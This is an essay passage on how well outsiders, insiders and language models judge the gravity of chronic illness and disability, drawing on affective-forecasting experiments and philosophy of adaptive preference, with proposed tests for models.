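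Bownds (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, quotes Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues as saying that another person's report is a better guide than imagination when people differ little from each other and imagine the event badly, but a worse one when they differ a lot and imagine it well. The events studied, a speed date and a mildly insulting label, are also far less serious than kidney failure, and only 25 women made forecasts in the dating experiment.

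Walsh and Ayton tested the idea on illness. They asked 591 people in Britain, nearly all of them students, to imagine a new diagnosis and predict their happiness after a year with it, from 1 (not happy) to 9 (very happy). One group read a description of kidney disease and dialysis. Another learned only that ten people who had lived with an unnamed condition for at least a year reported an average happiness of 6.5. A third group read both the description and the average, which came from ten real people with kidney disease.

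| What the forecasters read | Mean forecast | Position score |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 3.83 | 0 |
| Description and patients' rating | 4.36 | 0.20 |
| Patients' rating only | 5.69 | 0.70 |
| (Patients' own rating) | 6.5 | 1 |

Adding the description to the patients' rating made the forecasts much worse. People who had read that patients averaged 6.5 predicted 4.36 for themselves, only a fifth of the way from the uninformed forecast to the patients' answer. They knew the patients' rating but gave it little weight. If a language model gives outsiders' answers, it may likewise have been trained on accounts by people who lived through the events and given them little weight.

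To stop people drawing on what they already knew, Walsh and Ayton repeated the experiment with piciloma, an invented, incurable viral illness that causes occasional headaches and shivers. This time they gave the patients' rating as 3, 5 or 7. When readers saw only the rating, raising it from 3 to 7 raised their average forecast from 3.95 to 5.85, or by almost half as much. When they also read a description of the symptoms, their average forecast rose only from 4.59 to 5.42, or by about a fifth as much. Raising the number of patients behind the rating from 10 to 1,000 made no difference.

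None of these forecasters ever developed the illness, so Walsh and Ayton had to assume that the forecasters would have felt as the ten patients did. Ten is a small sample, but the Happier Lives Institute describes another study by Walsh and Ayton in which people with one of five chronic conditions averaged 5.9 and healthy people averaged 6.3, while healthy people's predictions for patients averaged 3.9.

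The size of the error makes it possible to work out how different people would have to be before one patient's rating became a worse guide than imagination. Forecasts from the description were 2.67 points too low on average and had a standard deviation of 1.72. Let s be the standard deviation of patients' own ratings, and suppose that forecasters can't tell how they would differ from the typical patient. The average squared errors are then

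imagining: 2.67² + 1.72² + s²

asking one patient: 2s²

Asking is worse only if s is above about 3.2. On a scale from 1 to 9, that would require a large share of patients to give ratings near one end or the other. A model that has read thousands of patients' reports can do better still, because the average of many reports has a squared error close to s² rather than 2s². So if a model does no better than the healthy forecasters, probably either it uses the reports poorly or the reports in its training text differ from what patients tell researchers.

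What patients post about a condition may well differ from what they would say in a survey, because people often post when something has gone wrong. A model could learn accurately from such posts, weight them heavily and still rate conditions as worse than surveyed patients do. Its ratings would then resemble those of outside observers, even though it had relied only on text written by patients.

Stories might correct people's forecasts better than a number alone does. Shaffer, Focella and colleagues (2015), in *Experience Narratives Targeting the Direction of Bias Reduce Affective Forecasting Errors*, tested accounts of common medical experiences, whose unpleasantness people typically overestimate. As the title indicates, narratives help when they counter a known error. Choosing them requires knowing which way people err, and nobody chooses a model's training text that way.

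To conclude that text doesn't convey gravity, researchers would have to rule out other explanations for a model's giving outsiders' answers. They could let a base model continue real patients' posts, ask it what patients report, and train a copy only on insiders' accounts collected from a representative sample. If the model still gave outsiders' answers in all three tests, researchers could reasonably suspect that something about the conditions doesn't get into what people write. A single outsider's answer from a chatbot would show only that its training and the question asked did not produce the insiders' view.

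### If the model matches insiders

1. The model judges the conditions to be about as bad as insiders report.
2. Insiders' reports measure how bad the conditions really are.
3. The model has lived through none of them.
4. A model whose judgments match insiders' reports knows how bad the conditions are.
5. So nobody needs to live through a condition to know how bad it is.

The third step is true of any current model. The fourth is doubtful, partly because a model can match insiders' ratings by repeating well-known findings or by rating everything favorably. It could also apply a general rule that people get used to things, without having learned anything about the particular condition.

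Healthy people can improve their forecasts with that rule alone. Walsh and Ayton describe how Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson compared two kinds of exercise. Exercises that reminded people of the parts of life the illness would leave unchanged had limited effect, while exercises that drew attention to emotional adaptation reduced the error. The participants thought about how their own feelings had changed over time and applied this to a condition they had never had, without learning anything new about it from patients.

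Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2005) tried such an exercise in *The impact of considering adaptation in health state valuation*. They gave 359 people a person trade-off, which asks how many lives saved in one group are worth as much as a given number saved in another. The groups were healthy people, people who already had paraplegia, and people who would survive but become paraplegic. Half of the participants first considered how they had coped with bad events and how they would cope with paraplegia.

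The exercise raised the value people put on saving paraplegic patients compared with healthy ones. It also brought the values for existing and new paraplegia to within 2% of each other. The two differed much more without the exercise, which makes sense if people were thinking of the shock of becoming paralysed. People who expect everyone to adapt have little reason to value a life less because the paralysis is new.

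The exercise did not work on every kind of question. It left time trade-off and standard gamble values unchanged in an experiment that Damschroder and colleagues ran with 1,117 people. The researchers speculate that thinking about adaptation changes how people expect an illness to feel but not how much they would give up to avoid it. The person trade-off doesn't fit this explanation well, since it also asks for a choice rather than a forecast of feelings. But the choice is about other people's lives, and perhaps people base such choices more on how those others will feel.

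A model that reasons before answering could do much the same exercise by itself. It might write that people usually adapt to disability, raise its rating and end up close to the insiders' mean. That rating would be useful, and using a general rule would not make it less correct, but the rule fails for conditions to which people adapt little. In their 2008 report, Damschroder and colleagues found that people gave higher values when they expected life with the condition to be less upsetting over time. Whether they were right depends on the condition, so a test has to include conditions that stay bad, which a model using only the rule would rate too high.

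Even if a model passed that test, it wouldn't show that lived experience is altogether unnecessary. The women who predicted their dates well hadn't met the man, but they relied on a rating from a woman who had. A language model relies on patients' accounts in the same way. Its success would show that a judge needn't have lived through a condition as long as other people have and have written about it. The specialists valued a colostomy much as patients did, which suggests that the same is true of human judges.

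This matters most for new conditions, such as a disease that has just appeared or an operation that leaves people with a kind of body nobody has had before, because there is no testimony to learn from. A model would have to work from similar conditions, as outsiders do, and similar wording might mislead it. Accurate judgments about dialysis would be weak evidence that the model could judge a new condition.

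### Knowing how bad something is and knowing what it is like

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way. She borrows Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When Mary first sees red, she learns what seeing red is like. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative. If it also changes what a person cares about, she calls it personally transformative, and she argues that having a child is usually both. Losing one's sight or partner is very likely both as well.

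One can apparently know how bad a condition is without knowing what it is like. The women who relied on a stranger's rating knew roughly how much they would enjoy the date without knowing anything about what it would be like. Similarly, a deaf sound engineer can read from a meter that one concert is louder than another. A language model that has read everything patients have written about dialysis resembles Mary in her room. If Paul is right, it doesn't know what dialysis is like, however closely its ratings match the patients', but it might still know how bad dialysis is.

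Paul would probably object that we can't measure how bad grief is separately from what it is like, the way we can measure loudness with a meter. She argues that people can't assign a value to an outcome of this kind before living through it, because its value to them depends on what it is like. On that view, someone who knows only that widows rate the first year at 4 out of 10 has a correct number but a poor grasp of what it measures. Most people would accept that this person lacks some knowledge. The disagreement is about whether it is knowledge of how bad widowhood is or of something else about it.

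A rating can't show whether a model understands what a condition is like, because someone who knows only how patients rate it can give the same number as someone who understands it. More detailed questions help a little. For example, a model could be asked which of two small changes to a dialysis patient's week would matter more, where no published study has the answer. If it chose as patients do, it would have learned more than a single average. But it could still have inferred the answer from what patients write, just as Mary, the color scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment who has never seen color, could work out which of two reds people find brighter.

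Paul also doubts that other people's testimony can settle a personal decision. In her best-known example, a person can choose to become a vampire, and every vampire recommends it. The vampires are sincere, but their tastes changed when they became vampires, and the person deciding doesn't share them. Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009) quotes Gilbert, who takes the opposite view. He thinks people mistakenly believe that everyone is remarkably different, and that an alien who knew all of one human being's likes and dislikes would know a great deal about the species. The experiments support him, but they tested only speed dates and unflattering labels, which don't change what anyone wants from life. A chronic illness may change that, and then an accurate forecast of the patient's feelings doesn't settle whether to judge her life by her values from before the illness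 or after it.

### Whether insiders' reports measure gravity

Both arguments assume that reports from people living with a condition measure how bad it is. If patients report good lives only because they have stopped wanting what they lost, a model that matches their reports may have learned how well people put up with the condition rather than how bad it is.

Jon Elster named this possibility in *Sour Grapes* (1983), after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He calls a preference adaptive when people unknowingly adjust what they want to what they can get, and contrasts this with deliberately learning to value what one has. People who adjust unknowingly usually belittle what they can't have, as the fox does, whereas people who change deliberately tend to find more to like in what is available.

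By this standard, most of the patients don't look like the fox. The dialysis patients in Michigan overestimated how happy healthy kidneys would have made them, so if anything they overvalued what they lacked. People with a colostomy would have given up some of their remaining life to be rid of it, so they seem to have still thought a normal bowel worth having. The former colostomy patients, who valued life with a colostomy about as low as the public did, fit the fable better. If people revise their view as soon as they have the alternative, the earlier view may have been a way of making the best of things, although these patients may also have misremembered.

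In Amartya Sen's version of the objection, people in lasting hardship learn to endure it cheerfully and stop wanting more than seems possible, without necessarily despising what they lack. Their hardship then looks smaller when measured by their contentment. One of his examples is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did, even though widows were among the most deprived people in the region. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes badly malnourished women in southern India who didn't think of their condition as unhealthy until they learned about it from a government programme.

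In these examples, insiders fail to report something a doctor could find by examining them. If patients' answers about disability are like the widows' answers about their health, outsiders may be right to expect disability to be worse than patients report. A model that gave outsiders' answers might then have learned how bad the condition is, and the argument that its answers show a failure to learn from text would be wrong at its second step.

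Elizabeth Barnes replied to this objection in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) and again in *The Minority Body* (2016). She argues that a preference isn't shown to be distorted just because the person has adjusted to their circumstances. Everyone adjusts, and we don't usually think that people content with being women or being gay have been fooled, even where their society makes those lives harder. We treat contentment as a distortion only when we already believe that the circumstances are bad. Disabled people who say they are content are disputing that belief, so an outsider who uses it to dismiss their testimony is arguing in a circle.

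Barnes's reply works better for disability than it would for the Indian examples. Malnutrition shows up in body weight and early deaths, whatever anyone thinks about it. With blindness, everyone agrees on the medical facts, and the dispute is about how much worse they make a life. Barnes, who writes about physical disability, doesn't claim that disabled people can never be mistaken. She thinks being disabled doesn't by itself make someone worse off overall, though it may make particular things harder. The patients who would give up years of life for full health disagree with her, at least about their own conditions. Anyone who accepts insiders' testimony has to accept theirs as well.

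Insiders' reports therefore seem to be strong evidence about gravity, but they don't define it. *Misimagining the Unimaginable*, a psychological review of research on chronic illness and disability, similarly concludes that patients misreport their well-being to some extent and that healthy people also mispredict it. If so, the truth about some conditions may lie between the two groups' judgments, and a model with a position score of 0.7 could be closer to it than one with a score of 1.

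One way to make progress is to ask what has changed in a patient who has adapted. According to *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*, the person may have learned to use a walking stick, swapped football for a sport that is easier on the knees, come to value different things, or lowered their expectations. Learning to use a stick makes life better by anyone's standards, but Sen worries about lowered expectations. In *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation*, Menzel, Dolan and colleagues (2002) also separate the elements of adaptation, and ask which of them make patients' ratings a morally questionable basis for sharing out resources. The title of Stolk and van Nooten's article recommends that values should expose the process of adaptation rather than its outcome.

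An experimenter could ask a model and patients for that level of detail too: how good life is with an amputated leg, and also what a person would have learned to do, what they would have given up and what they would no longer mind. A model might match the patients' overall rating but explain it wrongly, for instance by saying that patients had resigned themselves when most of them had learned to get about. Such a model wouldn't have learned how bad the condition is in any useful sense, even with a position score of 1.

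### When each side is right about something

Insiders and outsiders each seem to be right about some events. Dialysis patients' summaries of their moods matched the moods they recorded through the week, so patients are the better guide to how daily life on dialysis feels. Outsiders are right that some losses have lasting effects. *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being* includes divorce, the death of a spouse, unemployment and disability among these.

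Often each side is partly right. In *Does Happiness Adapt?*, Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) followed people who became disabled and estimated that they regained about 30% to 50% of their lost well-being, depending on the severity of the disability. An outsider who expects no recovery is therefore wrong, as is anyone who says that people adapt to everything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disability first lowers life satisfaction by 2 points. Someone who regains 40% of that still has a loss of 1.2 points, so a forecast of no recovery overestimates the lasting loss by 0.8 points, and a forecast of full recovery underestimates it by 1.2.

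Insiders can also be too hopeful about their own future. Peeters, Smith and colleagues found in two studies that people with new disabilities expected their well-being to improve significantly, but later reported little improvement. They had experienced the disability, but not the later stage they were predicting. A model that made the same predictions as these insiders would also have been wrong.

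Outsiders may also overestimate the gravity of some conditions and underestimate that of others. The Happier Lives Institute argues that people overrate the importance of physical conditions, which are easy to picture, and underrate mental illness and chronic pain. It cites research in which people with chronic pain were less satisfied with their lives than people with severe physical impairments. It also describes a study in which donors thought that homeless people would rate their psychological needs, such as meaning and purpose, at 6.81 out of 10 and their physical needs at 8.84. Homeless people rated both at about 8.5.

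Extreme pain may be an exception, since outsiders can infer a good deal from the name alone. In *Sick but satisfied*, people chose between a shorter life in full health and a longer one in poor health. When they were also told that the person was dissatisfied with their health, more of them chose the shorter life, except when the condition was extreme pain. The researchers suggest that in that case respondents had already assumed the dissatisfaction. Outsiders may therefore judge extreme pain about right but still underrate moderate pain that never goes away.

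If insiders are right about some conditions and outsiders about others, there is no single position score that a good model should have. A model with excellent judgment would look like an insider on daily mood during dialysis and like an outsider on whether a newly disabled person's hopes will come true. It could average 0.5 over a set of conditions, and so could a model that took sides at random. The experimenter therefore has to look at which conditions the model gets which way. Several patterns would be informative:

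| Pattern across conditions | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Insiders' answers only for dialysis, colostomies and other much-studied conditions | The model is reciting published findings |
| Insiders' answers wherever patients write a lot about their condition, outsiders' elsewhere | Testimony conveys gravity when there is enough of it |
| Insiders' answers for conditions people adapt to, answers that are too hopeful for those they don't | The model applies a general rule about adaptation |
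| The answer of whichever group the other evidence supports | The model has weighed the sources instead of taking a side |

These patterns overlap because researchers tend to study the conditions that many patients also write about. To tell whether a model is repeating published findings or drawing on patients' own accounts, the test would need conditions that have active patient forums but no published comparison of patients' and outsiders' ratings. The experimenter would have to collect those ratings.

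If the model matched insiders on some conditions but not others, even one match could refute the claim that text does not convey gravity, because that claim is about text in general. The insiders would have to be right, and recitation, cheerfulness and the general rule about adaptation would have to be ruled out as explanations for the match. The claim that nobody needs lived experience to judge gravity would survive only for the conditions on which the model succeeded. Failing on the other conditions wouldn't show that their gravity can't be learned from text, because the model may have read too little about them or given too little weight to what it read.

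Researchers should decide which group the independent evidence supports for each condition before they see the scores, because it is easy to find a flattering pattern afterward. A model that matched insiders or outsiders at random would match the better-supported group on at least eight of ten conditions about one time in 18. Ten conditions are therefore barely enough, even if every one has a clear right answer.
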